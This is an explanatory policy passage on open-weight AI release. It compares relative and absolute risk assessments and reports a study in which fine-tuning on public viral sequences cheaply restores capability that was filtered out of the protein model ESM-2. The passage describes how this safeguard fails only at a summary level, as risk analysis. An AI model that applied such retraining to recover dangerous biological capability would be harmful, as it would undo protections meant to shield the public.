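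The set of comparison models also changes quickly. OpenAI used Kimi K2 in August 2025, and eleven months later Inkling's card listed open models that included Kimi K2's successors, K2.5 and K2.6. Both developers found little added risk, but relative to different models, so their findings don't measure how much the risk from open models grew in between.

A developer can make the comparison only once, at release, but the weights stay in circulation. Attackers may later combine them with better search tools, new datasets or other AI systems.

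The alternative is an absolute limit. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good and denies that Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has ever sought to ban open models. An absolute limit doesn't rise with each release, but someone has to decide where to set it. OpenAI's High level, for example, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, which human trials have so far measured only imprecisely.

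Thinking Machines Lab says that finding no advance in dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", yet its published conclusion about Inkling is relative. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists both worst-case and marginal risk among the problems it wants researchers to study. Until better measures exist, assessing both absolute and relative risk, as OpenAI did, is more cautious than assessing either alone. The relative assessment shows whether a release would make matters worse now, and the absolute one gives developers a reason to stop even if others have already published something similar.

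### An open-weight protein model

Refusal training does not apply to a protein model like ESM-2, which takes amino-acid sequences and does not chat. Classifiers could screen sequences that users submit to a hosted version but would not protect a downloaded copy. That leaves filtering the pretraining data, which developers have sometimes used to justify publishing weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

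The fine-tuning results don't support that justification when the missing sequences are public. An attacker also loses little accuracy on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 650-million-parameter model lowered its accuracy on non-viral proteins by less than a tenth as much as it raised its accuracy on viral ones. When they trained the restored 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory measurements, its predictions for viral proteins were almost identical to those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

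The average compute needed to recover removed knowledge can also overstate the protection where it matters most. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance on the viruses that the researchers call pathogens of concern recovered with about a third of the compute needed for a group of bacterial and unclassified viruses.

Some protein models also use outside information, looking up related sequences when making a prediction, much as a language model consults a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues expect that filtering may work less well for these models, because a user could supply viral sequences without retraining. They tested only fine-tuning, so they don't know how large this effect would be.

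One proposal is to control access either to the model or to the data needed to train it on dangerous tasks. Controlling the model means hosting it, so that the developer can vet users and prevent them from retraining it freely. A developer could also try removable modules like those of GRAM, which its creators tested on language models, but public data on viruses would remain a weakness.

Controlling the data has support beyond this study. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the research institute RAND that proposes nine layers of protection against AI-enabled biological attacks. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Owens notes that restricting public data could slow research. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents may find ways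 around limits on any single tool or dataset.

A comparison with existing models might still favour release. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, so publishing another model like it might add little risk. Absolute risk is harder to judge than for language models, because nobody has established how a better score on viral proteins relates to danger. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code.

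If the missing sequences are public, the developer should judge the release as if the model were unfiltered. If the unfiltered model would be safe enough to publish, the filter does little harm and may deter some unskilled users. Otherwise, the developer should host the model and control who uses it.
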